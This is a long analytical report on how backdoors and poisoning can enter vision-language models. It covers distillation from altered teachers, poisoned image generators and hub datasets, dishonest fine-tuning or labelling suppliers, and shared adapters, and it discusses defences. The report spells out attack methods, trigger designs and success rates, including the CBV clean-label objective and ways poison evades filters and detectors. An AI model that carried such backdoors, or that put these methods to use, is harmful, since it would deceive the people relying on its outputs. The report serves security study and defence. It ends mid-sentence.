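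After training on clean photographs, the smaller Qwen student refused 73% of triggered test pictures and 5% of untriggered ones. Other settings gave success rates from 27% to 88%, but stronger attacks also made the student refuse more untriggered pictures. At 88%, it refused almost 16% of them, which the claims company would notice within a day. The 5% figure is an average over runs that differed widely. The attack also worked to some extent on the other five teacher-student pairs, though less well than when the training data contained triggered pictures.

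This is the most worrying result in the paper and the least understood. Fu and colleagues write that the mechanism "remains unclear". Measurements on a thousand clean photographs confirm that the altered teachers give refusal words a higher probability than normal teachers do, which supports the first half of the explanation. The second half is weaker because, under the simplified formula, a student's probability of refusing should settle near its teacher's, which the researchers trained to stay low. The formula doesn't predict a student that goes well beyond its teacher and refuses three quarters of triggered pictures.

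The tests also favour the attacker in some respects. Teacher and student appear to have trained on photographs from the same public set, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which set to use. All the students received the same kind of task, and refusal was the only planted behaviour. A refusal needs much the same few words whatever the picture, so small increases in their probability can add up across very different photographs. A false statement about one type of damage might not build up this way. A refusal would also do the claims company little harm, because a claim that the model doesn't assess goes to staff.

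### Text backdoors needed less help

Much the same group ran a parallel study on language models, *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and found a different pattern. The teachers complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, an uncommon but natural word. When the trigger appeared in only 0.5% of the student's training prompts (about fifty), students trained by on-policy distillation complied with 32% to 72% of triggered requests. At 2%, the most affected student complied with 89%.

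On-policy distillation was also the most effective way to pass on this backdoor. The table compares four methods at 2%, with the same Llama model as teacher and student.

| Method | Complies with triggered requests | Complies without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 16% |
| Training on the teacher's written answers | 57% | 7% |
| Matching probabilities on those answers | 62% | 8% |
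| The same, with the reverse divergence | 53% | 17% |

The 57% for written answers is consistent with Mansurov and colleagues' finding that written answers passed on almost nothing, because their training questions didn't contain the full trigger and these did. Written answers are therefore safe only as long as the trigger stays out of the questions.

The formula for the visual backdoors may explain why the text backdoors showed no long delay. It predicts a slow start when the student almost never produces the planted behaviour, as with a captioning model that never refuses a photograph. A small language model already complies with some harmful requests, so training can reinforce behaviour that already occurs. Text triggers may also be easier to learn than image triggers, as they were in *BackdoorVLM*. If the first explanation is right, a backdoor that makes the claims company's student write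 "pay in full" might need fewer triggered pictures than one that causes refusals, because the student already writes "pay in full" for many photographs. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The language-model study also tested behaviours other than compliance. One planted behaviour, labelling positive reviews as negative, succeeded in over 90% of tests with all four pairs of models. Labelling a review resembles choosing between "pay" and "refuse" more closely than refusing to answer does.

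It also offers a defence in which software replaces uncommon words in the question with synonyms before the teacher scores an answer, then checks whether the teacher's probabilities change sharply. If they do, the student learns from the probabilities for the reworded question. This cut compliance with triggered requests from 89% to 15%. Synonyms can't replace a trigger in a picture, but a developer might try something similar by blurring or cropping a copy of the picture.

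### Image generators that supply the pictures

A developer can also train a model on pictures from another model instead of answers. The claims company has few photographs of damaged violins, but an image generator could produce hundreds in an afternoon. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) backdoored image generators so that they add a faint pattern to every picture of one class, such as golf balls, and draw everything else normally. Ordinary prompts produce the pattern, and the developer sees correctly labelled pictures of golf balls. A model trained on them may learn that the pattern means "golf ball", and an attacker could then add the pattern to a picture of something else to make the model label it a golf ball.

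The models trained on these pictures were image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Half of their training pictures were real and half came from the generator. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded in 63% to 99.6% of tests, depending on the pattern. Simple patterns survived best, because generators tend to smooth away fine detail. When only half of the generator's own training pictures of the class carried the pattern, the success rate fell to 14–76%.

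Training a high-quality generator from scratch is expensive, so a real attacker would more likely fine-tune an existing one. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, in the obvious way gave a success rate of 2.5%. After the researchers designed a sturdier pattern and changed the training objective, the rates for two patterns were 46.5% and 63.7%. They used slightly stronger patterns in these tests than in the training pictures, which probably helped.

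The poisoned pictures are useful to the developer, which helps the attacker. On a set of larger photographs, adding them raised the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures from 82% to about 85%, so a developer who checks whether the synthetic pictures improve the model will find that they do.

None of these models was a VLM, but in one test Lu and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, and the attack still worked up to 64.5% of the time. So the patterns can survive the kind of encoder many VLMs use. A VLM that already recognises cracks would need a faint pattern less than a classifier learning the categories for the first time, so the attack might well succeed less often. On the other hand, image triggers in VLMs needed hundreds of examples to work, and here the developer would produce those examples without the attacker's help.

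Image generators are fairly easy to backdoor. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned 1% of the training data for ControlNet, an add-on that guides an image generator with a sketch or outline, and the trigger worked in about 90% of tests on one dataset. They counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet on Hugging Face. They did not train another model on the generated images, so they did not test whether the backdoor would pass to it.

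### Whose model would a developer learn from?

These attacks are a threat only if a developer trains a model from a teacher that an attacker has altered, and most known cases of distillation use reputable teachers, such as GPT-4 for LLaVA and Gemini for *ModernVBERT*.

A commercial model is the safest likely choice of teacher. It typically supplies written answers without the full set of probabilities, so a hidden backdoor has little chance of reaching the student model unless the developer's own questions contain the trigger. A virus-style infection could spread through the written answers, but the supplier's other customers would see the same strange passages and might notice them. The attacker would also have to poison the supplier's training data or work for the supplier.

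An official open checkpoint supplies its probability for every possible token, so backdoors transfer more easily. A larger checkpoint from the student's own family is the natural teacher for on-policy distillation because it divides text into the same tokens as the student. As De Muri and colleagues argue, an attacker can expect people to distil any capable open model, but the attacker would first have to compromise the model's developer or get people to download an altered copy.

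A community fine-tune is the most plausible source of a backdoored teacher, because anyone can publish one. The teachers in Fu and colleagues' visual experiments were of this kind, each an official checkpoint with a small adapter added. A developer might choose such a model because it does something the official one does badly, such as grading scratches on furniture. An attacker who published the model could also recommend a set of pictures to distil it on, and so get triggered pictures into the student's data. Fu and colleagues include the possibility of a recommended dataset in their language-model study.

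A company that trusts a stranger's model enough to distill it would often just use it directly, and the backdoor would then work at full strength. Distillation makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs the developer to match the teacher's probabilities instead of training on its written answers, and to train for long enough. The attack makes most sense against a developer who distrusts the stranger's model but believes that a new model distilled from it on clean pictures won't inherit the backdoor. None of these studies reports such an attack outside the laboratory.

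The claims company can avoid most of the risk with little extra work. It can have the teacher fill in forms for its old claims, compare a few hundred of them with what staff decided at the time, and train the student on the written forms alone. The student would lose some of the extra information in the teacher's probabilities, but that loss matters little for a form with four fields.

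## Would a poisoned dataset published for anyone to use be taken up?

The claims company has few photographs of damaged violins, so it may search a hub for a dataset that someone else has published. An attacker could have put a poisoned one there without any access to the company's systems. Many poisoning studies assume that the victim will use such a dataset, which leaves open whether anyone would choose it. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), for example, assumes that an attacker uploads a dataset or model with a claim of good performance and that the victim then uses it.

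### A backdoor with honest captions

*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a careful version of this assumption. Its attacker publishes a dataset and does nothing else, without knowing which model a victim will train or how. The attacker changes only the pictures, not the captions. Guo and colleagues don't count Shadowcast as clean-label because its attacker also writes new text, even though that text matches what a person sees.

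The backdoor makes a model write "dog" where a photograph shows people. Its trigger is one faint noise pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph. To plant it, an image generator redraws part of an ordinary picture so that an encoder finds it similar to a picture containing the trigger. In outline, the method tries to

maximise cos( F(x_p), F(x_t) ) over x_p, subject to d(x_p, x₀) ≤ τ

Here x₀ is the ordinary picture, x_p the poisoned version and x_t the picture with the trigger. F is the encoder, cos measures the similarity between two lists of features, and d measures the visible difference, which must stay below a limit τ. Unlike Shadowcast, CBV allows large changes to individual pixels, but only in the most important part of the picture, so the background has no suspicious specks. The researchers used a public CLIP encoder in place of the victim's.

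The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data for each of four VLMs. The table compares CBV's success on captions with that of earlier attacks and gives each model's accuracy on ordinary questions with and without poisoning.

| Model | CBV | Four dirty-label attacks | Best of five older clean-label attacks | Accuracy without poison → with CBV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.8% | 91.8–94.9% | 11.5% | 78.2% → 74.9% |
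| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 89.1–94.1% | 12.0% | 77.1% → 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.1% | 89.2–93.8% | 12.5% | 80.3% → 79.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 87.7% | 88.5–94.8% | 14.6% | 79.8% → 76.9% |

The attack worked about as well on questions about images and with other substitutions, such as a cactus for a piano. The older clean-label attacks target classifiers, which only have to learn a label, and they evidently transfer badly to models that write sentences.

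Guo and colleagues count a test as a success if the word "dog" appears anywhere in the output. They don't report how often an unpoisoned model mentions a dog when shown the same photographs, but this is probably rare, since the older attacks scored low. The attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 60% of the time with 2% poison and nearly 80% with 4%. A developer who has downloaded only the poisoned dataset can't detect the poison from the fall in ordinary accuracy, because measuring the fall requires a clean copy.

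The researchers tried four defences. Fine-pruning removes parts of the trained network, but removing 10% damaged the model without weakening the backdoor. TIJO, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected about 30% of the backdoors. STRIP looks for answers that stay oddly constant when the input changes, and Neural Cleanse looks for signs of a planted shortcut in the model. Neither method distinguished CBV from normal behaviour.

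None of these defences filters the dataset before training, which is when a cautious developer would want to catch the poison. The claim that the pictures look natural is supported by examples and similarity scores, but not by a test on human reviewers. Guo and colleagues report no experiment in which the victim mixes the dataset with other data, recompresses the pictures or recaptions them. So CBV is good evidence about a victim who downloads one dataset and trains on it unchanged.

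### What goes into a large mixture

The builders of general-purpose VLMs usually merge many datasets into a mixture, so a poisoned dataset has to get into the mixture first. To make their open instruction set, FineVision, comprehensive, Wiedmann and colleagues collected more than 200 sources from hubs, GitHub, project websites and shared folders on services such as Google Drive. The Cauldron, an earlier open mixture, combines more than 50 datasets, and the developers of two recent VLMs, Eagle2 and PerceptionLM, each report using about 200.

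Universities and companies made most of FineVision's sources, but individuals made some. The Hugging Face user OleehyO supplied 552,340 pictures of mathematical formulas, or 2.3% of the whole. Other personal accounts supplied 113,062 captchas, 3,013 invoices and receipts, and 300 diagrams with descriptions. Nothing suggests that any of these datasets is poisoned, but their inclusion shows that even a very small upload from a stranger with no institution behind them can get into a leading mixture.

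Wiedmann and colleagues describe a good deal of checking. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the scripts that converted each dataset to a common format, and a person reviewed every script. Software discarded broken files and checked for near-identical pictures. The team says it follows the sources' licences, but leaves stronger audits of the licences' origins to future work. It describes no check on the people who published the data. These measures are sensible for catching mistakes, but a well-formed poisoned dataset would probably pass them.

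Much of the poison would also survive the conversion. The software shrinks only pictures longer than 2,048 pixels on one side, so it leaves typical web photographs at their original size. For captioning datasets, it writes new questions but keeps the original descriptions, so an attacker's trigger word in the question would disappear, while the altered picture and its caption would remain. Builders of other mixtures change the data more. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes MAmmoTH-VL, an open mixture whose makers had models rewrite the sources' annotations as longer answers with reasoning. Such rewriting could remove a planted sentence, but not a change to the picture.

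Poisoned examples also make up a much smaller share of a mixture than of the original dataset. If 5% of a set the size of the invoice collection were poisoned, FineVision would gain about 150 poisoned examples among 24.3 million. If the number of examples matters more than their share, as it does for text backdoors, 150 might be enough for a trigger word but is probably too few for an image patch. At the same 5% rate, a set the size of the formula collection could hold 27,000 poisoned examples.

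The attacker's main effort goes into making a dataset that people want. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, counted 570,802 datasets on Hugging Face in December 2025, so an unremarkable upload will probably attract few users. An attacker who labels 3,000 invoices, most of them well and a few deliberately badly, may then wait a year for someone to include the dataset in a training mixture.

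Developers are more likely to use a poisoned dataset if it covers a narrow subject. A developer who wants photographs of everyday objects can use COCO, but one who wants photographs of cracked violins may find only one dataset, uploaded by an unknown user, and use it anyway.

### How far a stray item can travel

A poisoned dataset could reach a popular mixture indirectly, if a smaller collection includes it first and others then copy that collection. At least a dozen of FineVision's subsets came through MathV360K, which had gathered existing datasets.

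Builders try to keep the test questions used to compare models out of training data, because training on them inflates the scores. Leaks of this material give some idea of what builders' checks miss. Wiedmann and colleagues found that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in the Cauldron, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian-7M mixtures also appeared in public tests. The figure for FineVision was 1.02%, or about 176,000 images. When the team removed these images and retrained, scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points for the older mixtures and by 1.6 for FineVision, so the images had probably affected the models. The team still released FineVision with the images included, because a matching image doesn't prove that the test question leaked too.

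*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced how such leaks spread through text datasets. The researchers used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular fine-tuning datasets, then that of the datasets they were built from, and so on. This led them to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in a mathematics test called Omni-Math. Its makers had never added the test, and the questions had come in with other datasets. Another, open-instruct-v1, included a source more than once by different routes, and 46% of its entries were redundant. Such repetition would expose a model more often to any poison in the source.

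Li and colleagues left out image datasets, but VLM mixtures also contain text. FineVision includes about a million examples from OpenHermes-2.5, which Li and colleagues use to show how many layers of ancestors a dataset can have. Their map is also incomplete, because the agents could find only documented links. *OpenDataArena* (2025) notes that this documentation is scattered across papers, repositories and blogs, and rarely follows a standard form.

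In 2026 the firm Truffle Security scanned Hugging Face's public datasets for access keys that still worked, as Ayrey describes in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. The firm found a key for Infura, a blockchain service, that someone had pasted into a conversation with ChatGPT. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, included that conversation, and the same key ended up in 1,131 datasets. Of all the working keys it found, 44% were in more than one dataset.

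Nobody had tried to spread that key, and hardly anyone would have wanted it. An attacker can't count on spreading data as widely, since WildChat is unusually popular, and few of those 1,131 datasets may have been used to train anything important. But the case shows that one person's text can spread widely with no further effort, and that removing it from the original dataset would leave more than a thousand copies in place.

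### Copies, stolen accounts and later revisions

An attacker can borrow a reputation instead of building one, most simply by copying a well-known dataset, altering some examples, and uploading the result under a name that suggests an improvement. Several versions of a dataset often circulate for innocent reasons. Wiedmann and colleagues, for example, found three common variants of AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and merged them. Fake copies can also attract many downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports on an imitation of an OpenAI model that had an almost identical description and showed more than 200,000 downloads. That imitation contained malicious code, however, and people may be less eager to download a second copy of a dataset than a new model.

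A developer can compare a copied dataset with the original, which isn't possible with a new dataset. CBV's pictures would differ from the original's, though its captions would match. A developer who finds unexplained differences can use the original instead.

An attacker who steals the maintainer's account avoids this problem by changing the original. Developers' programs usually log in to a hub with an access token, which works like a password. Ayrey reports that the public datasets contained 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 let the holder change files and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation. One belonged to an administrator of several organisations that publish training data, and others to a data-labelling firm and to researchers at two AI laboratories. About 700 had leaked elsewhere and entered the datasets in copied text, while at least 63 owners had published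 their own tokens.

Ayrey's team confirmed that the tokens worked but didn't use them to change anything. Most of the 237 accounts probably didn't control a widely used dataset, though it is unclear how many did. Even so, finding such a token takes far less work than making a dataset good enough to become popular. Hugging Face automatically cancels tokens that its Enterprise customers expose in public repositories, but it only emails other users, and many ignore the email. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that standard security procedures for machine learning don't cover this kind of attack, in which someone alters an existing dataset under a trusted name.

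The legitimate owner could also make such a change by publishing a clean dataset, waiting for people to rely on it, and then revising it. Hugging Face keeps a dataset's earlier versions, and a developer can request a specific one, but a program that gives only the dataset's name gets the latest. Requesting the same version each time protects a developer much as hashes do for pictures at live web addresses, if that version was clean. FineVision stores its own copies of its sources, so a later change to a source wouldn't affect it unless the team imported the data again.

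An intruder inside the hub could in principle alter any dataset on it. An intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and attributes it to OpenAI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers when its software processed the files, so the attack did not depend on a model training on the dataset. The intruder took credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public datasets or models.

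### Has anyone found one in circulation?

No one appears to have reported a poisoned vision-language dataset in public use. Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* is the closest report, but it is anonymous and concerns a text dataset. The writer claims to have uploaded 1,050 code examples in October 2025, 50 of them with a backdoor, as a "cleaned" version of a popular set. It supposedly had 2,400 downloads in six months, until the writer reported it and Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours. Hugging Face reportedly replied that it had no way to warn the people who had downloaded it.

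There is little reason to rely on this account. The dataset's page no longer exists, and the article's picture of it is an AI-generated mock-up. The writer also complains that they couldn't find a way to view sample rows, although Hugging Face displays them for most public datasets. Even if the story is true, it shows only that the dataset was downloaded, and the writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on it.

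The published research doesn't show whether anyone would use a poisoned dataset either. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, because they didn't show that their backdoors survive the further training a realistic model receives. Guo and colleagues trained the victim models themselves.

The lack of cases is more reassuring for some kinds of poison than for others. Thousands of people look through popular datasets, and one of them would probably notice a few hundred photographs of people with captions about dogs, but CBV was designed to survive that sort of inspection. Truffle Security scanned most of the public datasets on Hugging Face for passwords, but nobody seems to have searched the hub's image datasets for poison on anything like that scale.

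## What can go wrong when fine-tuning or labelling is bought from another company?

Once the claims company has its data, it may pay a cloud service to train the model. It may also pay a labelling firm to fill in the forms that staff never completed for old claims. The two suppliers have very different powers. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates malicious contributors, who can alter some of the data but have no access to the training, from malicious trainers, who receive the customer's data and control everything that follows. An honest cloud service can also produce a poisoned model if somebody else has tampered with the training file.

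### What the customer sends and what comes back

Several companies sell fine-tuning on images. The customer uploads a file of examples, each with one or more pictures, a question and the desired answer, then chooses a base model and a few settings. Together AI's *Vision fine-tuning* estimates 15 to 60 minutes for a LoRA job on an eight-billion-parameter model with a few thousand examples. Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to model fine-tuning*, which applies only to its Beijing region, lists a price of ¥0.012 per thousand tokens for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of that size. If each claim takes about 1,200 tokens, three passes over 4,000 claims would cost about ¥170, or roughly $25.

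Google sells fine-tuning of its closed Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Image tuning* lists defect detection as one use. A tutorial, *Image tuning Gemini as GenAI quality control inspector*, shows how to train Gemini to sort product photographs into "Pass" and "Defect", which is nearly what the claims company wants.

OpenAI is closing its service for fine-tuning vision-language models. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* lists only one such model, GPT-4o. In May 2026, OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. Existing customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, and GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions will shut down eight days later. Microsoft also sells GPT-4o fine-tuning, and its *A Developer's Guide to Fine-Tuning GPT-4o for Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates it on photographs of dog breeds. Microsoft has extended its service, but only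 for organisations that were already customers by the end of March 2026.

| Service | How the pictures arrive | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Inside the file or from web addresses | Access to the model |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | From Google's storage or public web addresses | Access to the model |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen-VL models | From an uploaded dataset or Alibaba's storage | Access to the model |
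| Google Cloud, Llama 4 Scout | Inside the file or from Google's storage | The weights |
| Together AI, several open VLMs | Inside the file | Access to the model, or the weights |

The last column matters most for security. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) says that a customer can download an adapter from Together AI and run it anywhere, but can use OpenAI's tuned models only through OpenAI. Together AI also offers a complete checkpoint, according to its *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, and Thinking Machines lets customers of its Tinker service download what they have trained. Tuned Gemini models stay on Google's servers, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Download a fine tuned model*. Alibaba Cloud's *Fine-tune models in the console* states that customers can't access or download the trained weights, even when the base model is open.

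Live pictures are also a problem with services that accept web addresses. The claims company might check its pictures on Monday, but the owner of an address could replace one before the provider fetches it on Tuesday. Together AI avoids this by requiring the pictures to be embedded in the training file. Fireworks AI's *Supervised Fine Tuning* has the same requirement and offers a script for downloading and embedding them. If the company reviews the pictures after embedding them, the model trains on the same pictures the company saw.

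### A platform that plants the backdoor itself

A dishonest provider, or an intruder with the same access, can do anything a model trainer can, including adding examples, changing answers, starting from a different base model or editing the weights after training. It doesn't need to keep the poisoning rate low, because nobody reviews the data after the upload. An attack that uses a small image patch needs hundreds of poisoned examples, which would be hard for an outsider to insert into someone else's dataset but which a provider can easily add.

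Tests with very heavy poisoning, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, are therefore relevant here. The platform also has the customer's data, so it can choose a trigger that never appears in that data, plant it, check that it works and repeat the training if it doesn't. It doesn't need faint pixel changes like Shadowcast's, or captions that would satisfy a reviewer.

If the customer can use the model only through the provider's servers, a malicious provider doesn't need to interfere with training. It could train the model properly, let the customer test it, and later change the answers to selected requests. A customer who sees only the answers can't distinguish this from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. If the customer downloads the weights, the provider can't change that copy afterwards, so it has to hide any malicious behaviour in the weights before handing them over.

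Large providers restrict their own staff's access. For Gemini, Google Cloud trains a small set of extra parameters and combines them with the original model. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of foundation models*, an older document, describes storing those parameters in a separate project for each customer. Google's employees need a business reason to access that project, such as a request to investigate a fault, and the system logs their access. This makes tampering riskier for a single employee, though the customer must still trust Google to keep the log honestly.

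### An honest platform that trains on a poisoned file

A fine-tuning provider can do its job honestly and still return a model with a backdoor if the customer's data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues tested this by submitting poisoned examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted them, trained the model as requested and returned it with a working backdoor.

OpenAI checks fine-tuning data and models, but for other kinds of harm. It scans the pictures and drops any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, propaganda, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if it fails too often in any of them. A model that calls a cracked suitcase undamaged would pass in all 13. Li and colleagues count customers who upload harmful data as attackers, and OpenAI presumably wrote its tests with those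 customers in mind. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

The picture scan might stop some poison by accident. It would presumably drop Shadowcast's photographs of politicians, but its pictures of dashboard lights would pass. The scan might also drop honest claims if the photograph shows the customer's face reflected in the kettle.

A provider's own measurements can make a poisoned model look better than it is. A customer may keep the default setting on Alibaba's platform, which sets aside a random tenth of the training data for testing. If 50 of the customer's 4,000 examples are poisoned, about five of them end up in that tenth, and the model scores well on those five by repeating the false answers. The customer can upload a separate test set instead, but this helps only if its labels come from someone other than whoever labelled the training data.

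The usual training settings don't offer much protection either. Alibaba recommends three to five passes over a dataset of fewer than 10,000 examples, and extra passes made the image-patch trigger in *BackdoorVLM* more effective. Together AI leaves the vision encoder unchanged by default. Most of the attack experiments also left it unchanged, so their results should carry over reasonably well to a job with that setting.

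The starting model may also be poisoned. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains that a customer can supply a checkpoint from a site such as Hugging Face, provided it has the same architecture as a supported model. Google then fine-tunes that checkpoint, whatever it contains. Alibaba's service also includes on-policy distillation, the method Fu and colleagues used to pass visual backdoors from a teacher model to a student. This poses little danger if the teacher is one of Alibaba's own models, but much more if it comes from an unknown source.

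### Firms that supply or label the examples

A firm that sells finished examples chooses both the pictures and the text, so it can do whatever a dataset publisher can within its share of the data. A labelling firm controls only the answers, because the customer supplies the pictures.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that a data vendor could carry out on language models. The attacker supplies a small part of the fine-tuning set but controls nothing else, including the training settings and users' later requests. The trigger is the emotional tone of a request. The researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in an emotional style, such as anger, without changing the task, and paired them with the attacker's answer. Poisoning 1% of the training set took 364 such examples in a dataset of general instructions and 55 in the smallest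 of the three datasets. The attack succeeded in over 98% of tests on the four main models.

The rewritten requests have no suspicious word in common, so word filters had little effect. More worryingly, the attacker doesn't need to be present when someone uses the model, because some users will be angry anyway. The claims company would be safe from this attack if it sent the model only a photograph and its own fixed question. If it added the customer's description of the damage, an angry description might trigger the answer "pay in full". But Liu and colleagues make no claim about VLMs, and nobody appears to have tried an emotional trigger alongside a picture.

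A labelling worker can't add a green sticker to the company's photographs, but can write "no damage" for every cracked suitcase that already has a distinctive feature, such as a manufacturer's logo. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 claims show cracked suitcases of one brand. If a single firm labels all 80 and falsifies every label, the model never trains on a correctly labelled example of a crack in that brand.

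If the company divides the work at random among four firms, a dishonest one gets about 20 of the 80 and the others label 60 correctly. The simplified formula for false beliefs, p = k/(k + m), then gives

p = 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%

as the chance of a false answer, instead of something close to 100%. A real model wouldn't follow the formula exactly, but the dishonest firm clearly loses most of its influence. The same applies within a firm. One corrupt worker among twenty would see about four of the 80 suitcases if the firm hands out the work at random.

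Checking a sample also works better against a labelling firm than against a clean-label dataset, because the firm's false text contradicts what staff can see in the picture. If one firm falsifies all 80, staff who recheck 200 random forms should find about four of the false ones and have a 98% chance of finding at least one. They will also find innocent mistakes, but four mistakes about the same brand, all in the manufacturer's favour, would deserve a closer look.

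### Insiders, intruders and exposed files

The best-known case of sabotaged AI training happened inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research project's training runs. It said that its commercial products were unaffected and that online rumours were exaggerated, including claims that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 graphics cards and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued the former intern for about eight million yuan. By ByteDance's account, even a junior insider could disrupt training. Nobody alleged that the intern had planted a backdoor, which would have been harder to notice than a failed run.

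Outsiders have reached training systems as well. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that intruders had spent about seven months breaking into exposed servers that ran Ray, open-source software for spreading AI jobs across many machines. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and access keys. Oligo warned that they could also have altered models during training, but reported no case of this. To profit from a backdoor, an intruder would first have to work out what an unknown company's model is for, whereas mining makes money immediately.

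There is evidence that labelling firms have been careless with security. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, one of the largest, had kept project documents for customers such as Meta and Google in files that anyone with the link could open. One of the working Hugging Face tokens that Ayrey found in public datasets belonged to a data-labelling firm. Neither case is known to have led to changed labels.

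No fine-tuning provider or labelling firm seems to have been publicly caught planting a backdoor in a customer's model. This is only mildly reassuring when the customer never receives the weights, because hardly anyone except the provider could investigate.

### Why a contract deters some suppliers and not others

A large provider has far more to lose than it could gain by cheating the claims company. Suppose its cloud business earns a billion dollars a year and tampering carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it. Counting only one year's earnings, the expected loss is a million dollars, which is probably more than anyone could make by skewing decisions on claims for kettles and suitcases. Only a much larger gain, or pressure from a government, would give the provider a reason to tamper.

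A small firm that began renting out graphics cards last month has no such business to protect, and a fraudster could set one up to carry out an attack. An intruder who breaches a large provider has little reason to care about its reputation, because the intruder doesn't share the loss. An employee risks dismissal and prosecution, as the ByteDance case suggests, so access logs matter more than the wording of the customer's contract.

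Contracts with labelling firms offer even less protection. The firm may sign one and pass the work to subcontractors who have never heard of the customer. A suitcase manufacturer that wants fewer payouts could cheaply bribe a subcontractor to label cracked suitcases as undamaged. To enforce the contract, the customer would have to prove that the false labels were deliberate, which is hard because tired workers also miss cracks.

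### What a customer can check

The simplest precaution is to test the model on old claims that staff have decided themselves and that no supplier ever sees. This can expose a false belief, because it shows up on ordinary pictures, but the company has to check the results for each brand separately. A random test set of 500 claims would contain only about ten cracked suitcases of the brand in the example, and ten mistakes among 500 wouldn't alarm anyone. Even checking each brand wouldn't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

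With a hosted model, the company should repeat the test after launch. It can mix old claims into the daily ones so that the provider can't easily tell which requests are tests. This would catch a general change in the model, but not one that applies only to photographs with a green sticker.

At about $25 a run, the company could also train a second model with a different provider and send every claim on which the two models disagree to staff. A backdoor planted by one provider wouldn't be in the other's model, so the models would disagree on a fraudulent claim with a green sticker. They would often disagree for innocent reasons too, and the company would have to pay to run both. If the poison is in the training file, both models will learn it, so to guard against a data vendor, the company would have to train the second model without that vendor's examples.

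An audit of a labelling firm is most useful if the firm records who labelled each example. The company can then trace a cluster of odd answers to one person and recheck the rest of that person's work. Auditing a training platform is harder, because a log of who accessed a system doesn't show which data went into a model.

*Attested training* aims to prove that. The platform trains inside a protected part of the processor, which the operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, and the hardware signs a record of the job:

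σ = Sign_K( H(base weights), H(data), H(program and settings), H(final weights) )

H is a cryptographic hash, like the fingerprints that protect web pictures, and K is a secret key built into the hardware. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compares the hashes with its own. Extra training examples, a different base model or a later edit to the weights would each produce a mismatch. These checks would not reveal poison in the customer's own file, because the record proves only that the platform used that file.

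Attestation also protects better against an intruder on the network than against the owner of the machine. A dishonest platform has physical access to its servers. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, researchers with that access attached cheap equipment to the memory and extracted attestation keys, which let them forge signatures.

A customer who receives the weights could try a rougher check. When Google tunes an open model, it saves up to ten checkpoints, usually one after each pass over the data. The customer could load the second-to-last checkpoint elsewhere, repeat the final pass and compare the result with the model Google delivered. The customer would need the exact settings and the order of the examples, and the results would differ slightly even without tampering. The check also covers only the final pass, so it couldn't rule out tampering in earlier ones.

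A job as small as the claims company's may be easier to do without the platform. Yasuno's bridge-inspection model needed only a consumer graphics card, so a company with a few engineers could do the same in its own office. It would still depend on whoever labelled the data and whoever published the base model.

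## What can a shared adapter or checkpoint hide in its weights?

The claims company could skip most of the training by downloading a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned to assess damage. The download could be a complete checkpoint or an adapter that fits the base model the company already uses. Both are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do when an image contains a green sticker.

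An attacker who publishes a backdoored adapter or checkpoint chooses all the training pictures and answers and runs the training, which avoids most of the difficulties of the other routes. No one else handles the data, so no one else can recaption or filter it. Software that blocks malicious code in model files doesn't catch this, because the backdoor is in the weights. The attacker still has to get somebody to download and use the model, which isn't easy.

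### Merging keeps the backdoor

A user can keep an adapter in a separate file, or add its changes to the base model's weights once and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint, a step known as *merging*:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here W is one of the base model's matrices and (α/r) · BA is the adapter's change to it. The merged model gives the same results as the base model with the separate adapter, so the backdoor still works. The merged checkpoint also has the same shape as the original, and nothing in it marks which part of each number came from the adapter.

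People also merge several adapters to combine their skills. With two, the model computes

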